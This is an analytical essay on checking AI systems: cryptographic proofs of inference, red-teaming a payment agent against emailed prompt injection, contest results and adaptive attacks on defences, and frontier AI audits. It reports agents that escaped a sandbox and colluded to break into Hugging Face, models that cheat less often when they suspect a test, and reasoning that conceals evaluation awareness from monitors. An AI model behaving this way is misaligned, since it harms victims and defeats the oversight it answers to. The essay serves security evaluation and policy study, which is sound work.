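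Model weights are harder to check than either kind of code. Reading the training program shows how a company made the weights, but nobody can yet read the weights themselves well enough to rule out a backdoor. A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights haven't changed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A stolen chip key does not help an attacker forge a zero-knowledge proof. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, which, like a fingerprint, identifies the weights without revealing them and prevents the vendor from swapping in others later. With each answer, the vendor supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. The firm can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

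A simpler check shows why verification can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the vendor says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Doing the multiplication again by the ordinary method takes n³ small multiplications. The firm can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

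A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is negligible for large p.

Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks of this sort, on committed numbers that the verifier never sees. The vendor does far more work than the verifier because it must both run the model and construct the proof. Steps other than multiplication can be especially slow to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a company trained a model, one such step, softmax, took 56–64% of the proving time for models with between one and two billion parameters.

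The time needed to produce a cryptographic proof varies widely. *DiFR* (2025) reviews earlier systems, including one that took 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests another system, zkLLM, on a model of that size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures proofs for the much older GPT-2 on ordinary processors.

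| Source | Model size (parameters) | Text covered | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | 7 billion | 1 token | 44 minutes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | one inference | 6.5 minutes |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | about 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 8.8 minutes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes, for the operations it covers |

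The tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table gives a range of results but does not rank them. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and a prover that handles the finished text in one pass could take much less time.

Checking a proof is already fast. The verifier needed 2.4 seconds to check zkLLM's 183-kilobyte proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait for a proof but doesn't remove the computation needed to produce it.

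*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check. The vendor commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals selected parts of it, and the verifier needs about 12 milliseconds. But the vendor has to reveal some of its weights, and each check covers only part of the computation.

The leading commercial models are much larger than any in the table, so full proofs of their everyday answers remain impractical. A firm with a small model might still ask for a proof before any payment over $10,000, since a few minutes' delay on an invoice hardly matters. The proof would show that the agreed model proposed the payment when given that email, but it would be equally valid if the thief had written the email.

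Such a proof also doesn't keep the firm's mail private, because the vendor normally has to read the mail to run the model and produce the proof. The firm would still need confidential computing, or a model on its own machines, to enforce its rule about confidential mail.

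## What red teaming can and cannot show

Red teaming is an organised way to find out whether a thief could write an email that makes the payment agent's model propose a bad payment. A cryptographic proof cannot show this, so testers have to write emails as a thief would and see what the agent does with them.

### How a red-team exercise works

Testers start from a threat model. In the firm's threat model, the payment rule has to hold only against thieves who send email. If a tester phones an accountant and persuades her to approve a false invoice, he has found a real weakness, but it falls outside the claim the firm wanted to test.

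The organisers also decide how much the attackers may see. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent would read during its work. Attackers knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They could see the conversation so far and which tools the agent had used, but not the tools' full definitions.

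A real thief would usually know less about the firm's agent than the contestants did, but he could send a follow-up email that built on the agent's reply, which the contest did not allow. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems slightly too strong, because more skilled attackers might have done better under the same rules.

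The result also depends on who attacks and for how long. A student with one afternoon and a professional team with three months can test the same agent under the same rules and reach opposite conclusions.

Red-teaming results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In this contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. Most scenarios required both. In those scenarios, an attack that got an agent to pay a thief would have counted as a failure if the agent mentioned the payment in its reply. The contest's figures therefore leave out some attacks that would do real damage.

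After the exercise, the vendor fixes what it can and the testers try again. The testers need new attacks for this second round. If the vendor trains its model on the 20 emails that worked and then tests it on the same 20, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned to recognise those emails.

### Comparison with penetration testing

Penetration testers have worked this way on ordinary software for decades, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should be a branch of that older practice. The largest difference it describes is that flaws in AI models are harder to repair. A flaw in ordinary software often comes from one isolated mistake, which a small change to the code fixes, but many of the best-known flaws in AI models have no known fix. For more than ten years, researchers have studied images that fool image-recognition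 models, and they have made little progress in making the models robust.

Ordinary computing has a few flaws like this too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block particular exploits, make attacks harder and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with reports that treat each working attack as one instance of a class of flaw. If testers fool the payment agent with an email about changed bank details, the vendor may be able to block that email quickly, but the agent will still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

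Working out why an attack succeeded is also harder with a model than with ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty line and see which other inputs would trigger it. The tester mostly sees the model's inputs and outputs, so the vendor can't easily tell how many other emails would work for the same reason.

AI red teams and traditional red teams test largely different things. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the traditional kind. None of the traditional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. An AI red team could spend two weeks trying to fool the payment agent's model without noticing that the agent has permission to edit the list of approved suppliers. Attackers take whichever route is easiest, including ordinary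 software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their sandbox through a service for fetching software packages.

### Results from public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the largest early test of AI agents, a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for prizes totalling $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these made an agent break its rules. AI judges gave quick initial rulings, and human experts from government institutes heard the appeals.

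Attackers got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a document or a log file, worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The higher rate is a problem for the payment agent, whose job is largely to read strangers' documents.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks made models misbehave on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. All of these attacks had worked at least once before, so the rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks rather than to a beginner.

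An attack that works on one model can also work on others. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models tended to succeed against the weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. A firm that has one model check another's work should therefore probably buy the two models from different developers.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later contest that covered 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers switched off extended reasoning on most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so customers who leave it on may get different results.

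The success rate of a red-teaming exercise depends on the denominator. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and a vendor could truthfully quote either. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) add in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that success rates can change from one session to the next, and that comparing them across different applications can mislead.

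Successes in that contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end. If the attackers had been running out of weaknesses, successes per attempt should have fallen. Another week would probably have produced many more successes.

Gray Swan now runs these contests often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by several AI companies, for attacks on production agents, which include the software that companies ship around their models. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new version with $300,000 in prizes.

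The most recent results come from a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers broke the most robust of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts and the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. A buyer can reasonably prefer GPT-6.1 Terra on this evidence. But these figures can't be compared with those from 2025 to find a trend, because the tasks and the attackers changed along with the models.

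### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of old attacks against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading this can be. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded. Some of the new attackers were programs that proposed many attacks, scored them, and kept and revised the most promising. Others were people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

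| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's real request | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that attackers don't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when attackers knew how it worked |

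Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the old fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters in the study. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

The study has limits. Its attackers had plenty of computing power, since the aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The success rates can't be compared across defences because the tests differed. All 12 defences tried either to make a model resist malicious text or to detect the text. None took a permission away from the model, which the firm does by giving the bank password to the guard program instead. The results are a good argument for the firm's design.

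On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a vendor can also hire several testers.

These results show why a successful attack counts for more than a failed one in red teaming. If one email gets the agent to pay a thief, the claim that no email can do so is false, however many others failed. The firm only has to confirm that the success was real and fell within the threat model. It should also check which claim the attack disproved. If the model attempts the bad payment but the guard program refuses it, the testers have disproved only the claim that the model resists such emails.

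A failed attack is evidence of security only to the extent that the attackers were capable and unrestricted. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". After repeated failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate, but the bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. The MELON defense looked noticeably better against attackers who didn't know how it worked, and real attackers may find out.

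Pay can also affect how hard red teamers try. In the 2025 contest and the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the prize pool came to less than $100 per participant. Some people will work hard for a place on a leaderboard, but a thief who could steal $190,000 has a stronger incentive to keep trying.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, gives a typical negative result. The company reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", and that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. To interpret the first statement, a reader needs to know how hard people looked, because either a very strong defence or a short search could produce the same result.

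### What rising attack costs show

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it takes enough effort. In the email contest *LLMail-Inject*, teams eventually beat the strongest defence, but the successful ones first failed more than five times as often as they did against the weakest.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost less than $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows only that such an attack, if one exists, costs more than the test could measure. These results are from July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

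Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of safeguards against help with biological weapons, in which a single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Needing that many attempts would not deter anyone by itself, but making 24 could be rather troublesome if the developer closes accounts after two or three suspicious requests.

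An attack on the payment agent is profitable only if the thief steals more than the attack costs. Suppose a working attack costs $20,000 to develop and the firm limits payments to $5,000 a day. A thief who gets one day's payments before the firm notices loses $15,000. But if the same email works on ten firms that use the agent, the thief steals $50,000 and makes a profit of $30,000. Because attacks on models spread easily from one target to another, a vendor should compare the cost of an attack with the combined losses of all its customers.

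Making a model harder to break can benefit society less than it benefits the firm using the model. A thief who wants that firm's money has to beat the agent it uses, but someone who wants help making a weapon can try every model on the market and use the weakest. This is why FAR.AI subtitled its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Making Claude expensive to break does little to stop a person who can break Grok for $300.

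The effort an attack takes can also fall quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing with each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests, and that the company's existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses and fix them before wider release.

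This is a better approach than training on a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on images, models became meaningfully robust only when trained against attacks that adapted during training, and only to the kinds of attack included. They also warn developers not to treat any automated attack as the target to beat. A model trained to resist GPT-Red should do well against it, so a customer would learn more from how the model does against people who attack in other ways. If OpenAI can build such an attacker, criminals may eventually have one too, and cost estimates based on the hourly rates of human experts will then be much too high.

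### Models that recognise their testers

Red teaming also assumes that a model treats testers like anyone else. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in *user awareness in frontier models* that this is not quite true. They gave Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity across 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The model learned who the user was from an email address and a short note about their work, much as it might in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

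The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and refused borderline requests about equally often.

Some people's names had much larger effects. With the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own stated choices fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the name of the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. When Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, 22 became less confident, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

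Models rarely mention any of this in their written reasoning. An older model, GLM-4.6, referred to the user's identity in 64% of cases, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore miss the effect almost every time.

Zhong and colleagues mostly measured models' self-reports and their answers to set questions, not how well the models resisted attack. Shifts of one or two points would not change the result of a contest in which one model breaks 38 times as often as another. Still, the study gives red teams a reason to work from ordinary accounts under unfamiliar names, which takes little effort.

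A model that knows it is being tested may be a bigger problem than one that knows who is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the company's tools found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

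A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it tested cheating rather than prompt injection. But if a model is also more wary of instructions in emails when it suspects a test, red teaming will make it look more secure than it is.

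In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that experts disagree about how to test AI models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks testers must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by human review of random samples of ordinary use, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

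Both arguments have merit, but Steinhardt's is stronger for security. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, a random sample of 1,000 emails has only about a 10% chance of including an attack. A sample with no attacks would show only that the agent handles honest invoices properly, which the firm probably already knew. Sampling would work better for faults that appear often in everyday use, such as misreporting finished work.

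The firm can get some of the benefits of both by hiding its tests in ordinary traffic. A tester could send the live agent an invoice from a plausible supplier, with an injected instruction to pay an account that the firm secretly controls. The model would have little reason to suspect a test, and the firm would not have to wait for a real attack. This is harder to arrange for the most serious risks, because nobody wants a live system to give real instructions for making a weapon, even to a tester.

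### Red teaming for show

Critics have long suspected that some red teaming exists mainly to reassure people. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* shares three authors with an earlier paper that raised this suspicion in its title, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024).

The later paper collects several complaints about AI red teaming. Red teams often don't state their threat model, or they test the model and ignore easier ways to do the same harm. Researchers compete for small gains in attack success rates without asking what damage would follow. Some report getting a model to produce dangerous text but don't check whether a web search would have found the same thing.

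The public contests avoid much of this complaint because they publish their rules, numbers and criteria for success. It applies better to private exercises, where a vendor can choose inexperienced testers, give them a week, rule out the most promising attacks and announce that experts found nothing serious. Nearly any system, sound or not, would pass such a test, so passing should hardly change the firm's beliefs.

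One vendor of a payment agent might write that leading experts have "extensively red-teamed" its product. Another might write that four testers, who had read the guard program's code, spent three weeks sending email to the version now on sale. They got the model to propose 11 payments to false accounts, and the guard program refused all of them. The vendor then retrained the model, and a new team got it to propose four such payments in another three weeks. The second vendor gives a buyer far better reasons to choose its product, even though it reports 15 failures.

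Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the written rules of engagement that penetration testers use. Before the work begins, both sides agree on its scope, the attackers to imitate, the actions that are off limits and what the testers will deliver. The company being tested promises legal protection to testers who act in good faith and lets them publish their findings after a grace period. The testers promise to stay within the agreed limits and to report flaws responsibly. Both sides also agree on who will warn other companies that may have the same flaws.

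Researchers once found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

FAR.AI has proposed a common minimum for the defences themselves. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards includes only measures that some developers already use in their products, so a company can't easily object that they are impractical. The standard would help with the problem of the weakest model. But a company could implement every measure badly, so someone would still have to attack the system to find out whether the defences work.

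Legal protection for testers affects the quality of red-teaming evidence. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to protect good-faith security research. Outside testers who could lose their accounts or be sued over a successful attack have a reason to stop early. The company may then treat the lack of reported break-ins as evidence that its model is secure.

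## Independent audits of AI companies

In an audit, an independent examiner checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. Testers who attack the payment agent learn how one version of one product behaves, but someone has to go inside the company to learn whether the vendor's executives read the test report, whether a riskier version is running on the vendor's own computers, or how many earlier reports the vendor withheld.

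### What an audit adds to testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Some of its authors work for organisations that could carry them out, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in what it recommends. But the paper's description of current practice is hard to dispute. Most outside evaluators get the same access to a model as any customer. When companies grant more, they usually do so under confidential contracts, and some don't name the evaluators in their reports.

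The vendor of the payment agent has good reason not to publish how its filters work, because thieves could use the description to get past them. An auditor can study the filters in private and publish only a conclusion. The firm, its insurer and a thousand other customers can then use that conclusion without repeating the work, but they all depend on the auditor.

An auditor can also examine the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the whole company to be the main unit of analysis, because an audit can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this happens:

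- The auditor examines the best-behaved model and misses a riskier one. An audit of OpenAI's commercial models could have missed the research model behind most of the damage to Hugging Face.
- The settings change. The vendor switches on a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit, and the model is the same but the product isn't.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A program that only reads mail and a program that only sends it may both be harmless until someone connects them.
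- The company guards its product well and its secrets badly. If a thief can copy the model weights, strong passwords on the public service hardly matter.

Their plan covers the companies that develop frontier models, not those that build products on them. But an audit of the payment agent's vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the developer of the model the agent uses.

### From scope to published opinion

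An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope, its criteria and each side's duties. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measurements and standards for success before they see any results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that a guard program let through two bad payments out of 500 might decide only then that two is acceptable.

Independent audits of frontier AI do not yet have an agreed set of sufficiently detailed criteria. This is a weakness because, without such criteria, an auditor's opinion is close to what the UK government's guidance calls advice rather than assurance.

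Next, the auditors get access. They may read sensitive documents on the company's premises or on laptops that the company monitors, but the company should not be able to watch their tests or train its models on those tests. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. Financial auditing has similar rules.

The auditors then gather evidence. They might repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare its written release policy with the record of a release, and ask engineers how decisions get made in practice. They also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

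The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors or add evidence. Its objections and the auditors' replies go into the record, and disputes that the two sides can't settle go to arbitration. The company has the most opportunity to soften a finding at this stage, so a written record of its requests is valuable.

The final report gives the scope, including anything the auditors left out and why, and then the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. Directors and executives receive the full text, and regulators sometimes do too. The public gets a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the report list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as a particular model version, so that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change.

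### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can follow all these steps and still deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much each deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
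| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key models; samples of training logs; safety cases, decision records and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release process |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, the training data and the computing records; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
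| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware attestation, taking sample chips apart, rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even assuming it tried to cheat |

The levels differ most in how much the auditors rely on the company's word. At AAL-1, they take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a model the company never mentioned. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, the remaining risk is mostly that there is an evasion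 technique or a cryptographic weakness that no expert knows about.

So audits at the two lower levels can catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Suppose honest companies pass an AAL-1 audit 95% of the time, and companies hiding a dangerous model pass 90% of the time because the auditors never see it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the firm learns almost nothing from a pass about whether the company is honest. It may still learn something useful about the model the auditors did see.

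Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first audits to reach AAL-1.

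A January 2026 paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time. One obstacle is that auditors have to know what nearly all of a company's chips were doing to rule out a secret training run. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records leave 2% of their time unexplained, the missing time equals 2,000 chips running around the clock.

The records also have to be impossible for the company to forge. Cryptographic proofs are too slow for this. Hardware attestation is weakest against people with physical access to the servers, and at AAL-4 the company suspected of cheating has that access. Trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure environments in which neither auditor nor company has to expose its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

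The organisational obstacles are just as large. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors, an overseer who can inspect their work, and funding from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and the best-known outside investigation of an AI company in 2026 fell far short of AAL-3.

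### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that OpenAI would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on July 29. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about how the work was done and what the terms left out.

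Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, on contract to METR, did the work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The formal window, which OpenAI chose, was somewhat wider, from June 26 to July 13, but Wijk and colleagues write that nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

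The terms limited the investigation to seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, how OpenAI investigated, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

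Within those limits, the investigators had extensive evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

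To check whether OpenAI had held back many of the relevant transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

The check improves the evidence but doesn't make it independent, since both sets of records came from OpenAI. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, the agents had also gained control of the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anything important changed, but they can't rule it out.

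Their first two visits show the risk of letting a company pick the sample. They worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't receive a set chosen by a simple rule, that the agent had used the message board, until the third visit. If the work had ended after the two planned days, the public report would have relied on a quarter of the evidence, chosen by the company under investigation.

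The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that Sol lied to them. A model from another developer would have been a better choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts.

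### What the investigation could support

The report gives good evidence that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. These claims rest on large amounts of raw data that outsiders handled themselves. The report's account of the agents' motives is weaker because it depends on what the agents wrote about themselves and on another model's interpretation of what they wrote.

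The independent report gives no support to the claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem, or to OpenAI's own account of the incident, which came out on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Readers who see the two reports appear together could easily assume that one confirms the other.

The investigation was a good study of what the agents did, but it was not an audit of OpenAI, and it fits awkwardly on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The investigators saw the raw reasoning of more than a thousand agents, which is more than most auditors would see at AAL-1. But they examined almost nothing about the organisation, where the failure occurred when staff let the test continue after the June 27 alarm.

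Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents, but one commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wrote that the method "would fail catastrophically" against "the real deal". Another compared it to an earlier inquiry at OpenAI that they considered more or less a cover-up. A third agreed that the investigation's limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back for more.

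The comparison with a cover-up seems to me an unfair reading of the document, because a company that wanted to hide the affair would not have handed over a thousand transcripts of its agents plotting.

The stronger criticism is that all of this depended on OpenAI's permission. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, has the legal power to demand evidence and doesn't negotiate its questions with the airline. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, and called the outside access another voluntary step.

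### Promised and required audits

Two promises from the autumn of 2026 would give outsiders more regular access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, and the company has since begun working with them. An embedded evaluator could watch the company decide, for example, whether to continue a test after an alarm, instead of reconstructing the decision a month later from records the company supplies.

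The other promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

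1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

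This structure is sensible, and large companies already use a similar one for their finances. But the accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

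Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point is correct. A three-week AAL-1 audit and a multiyear AAL-3 audit would both satisfy the third layer, and a visit from a consultant sympathetic to the company might too.

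California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover with their own list. They found that both laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

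Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

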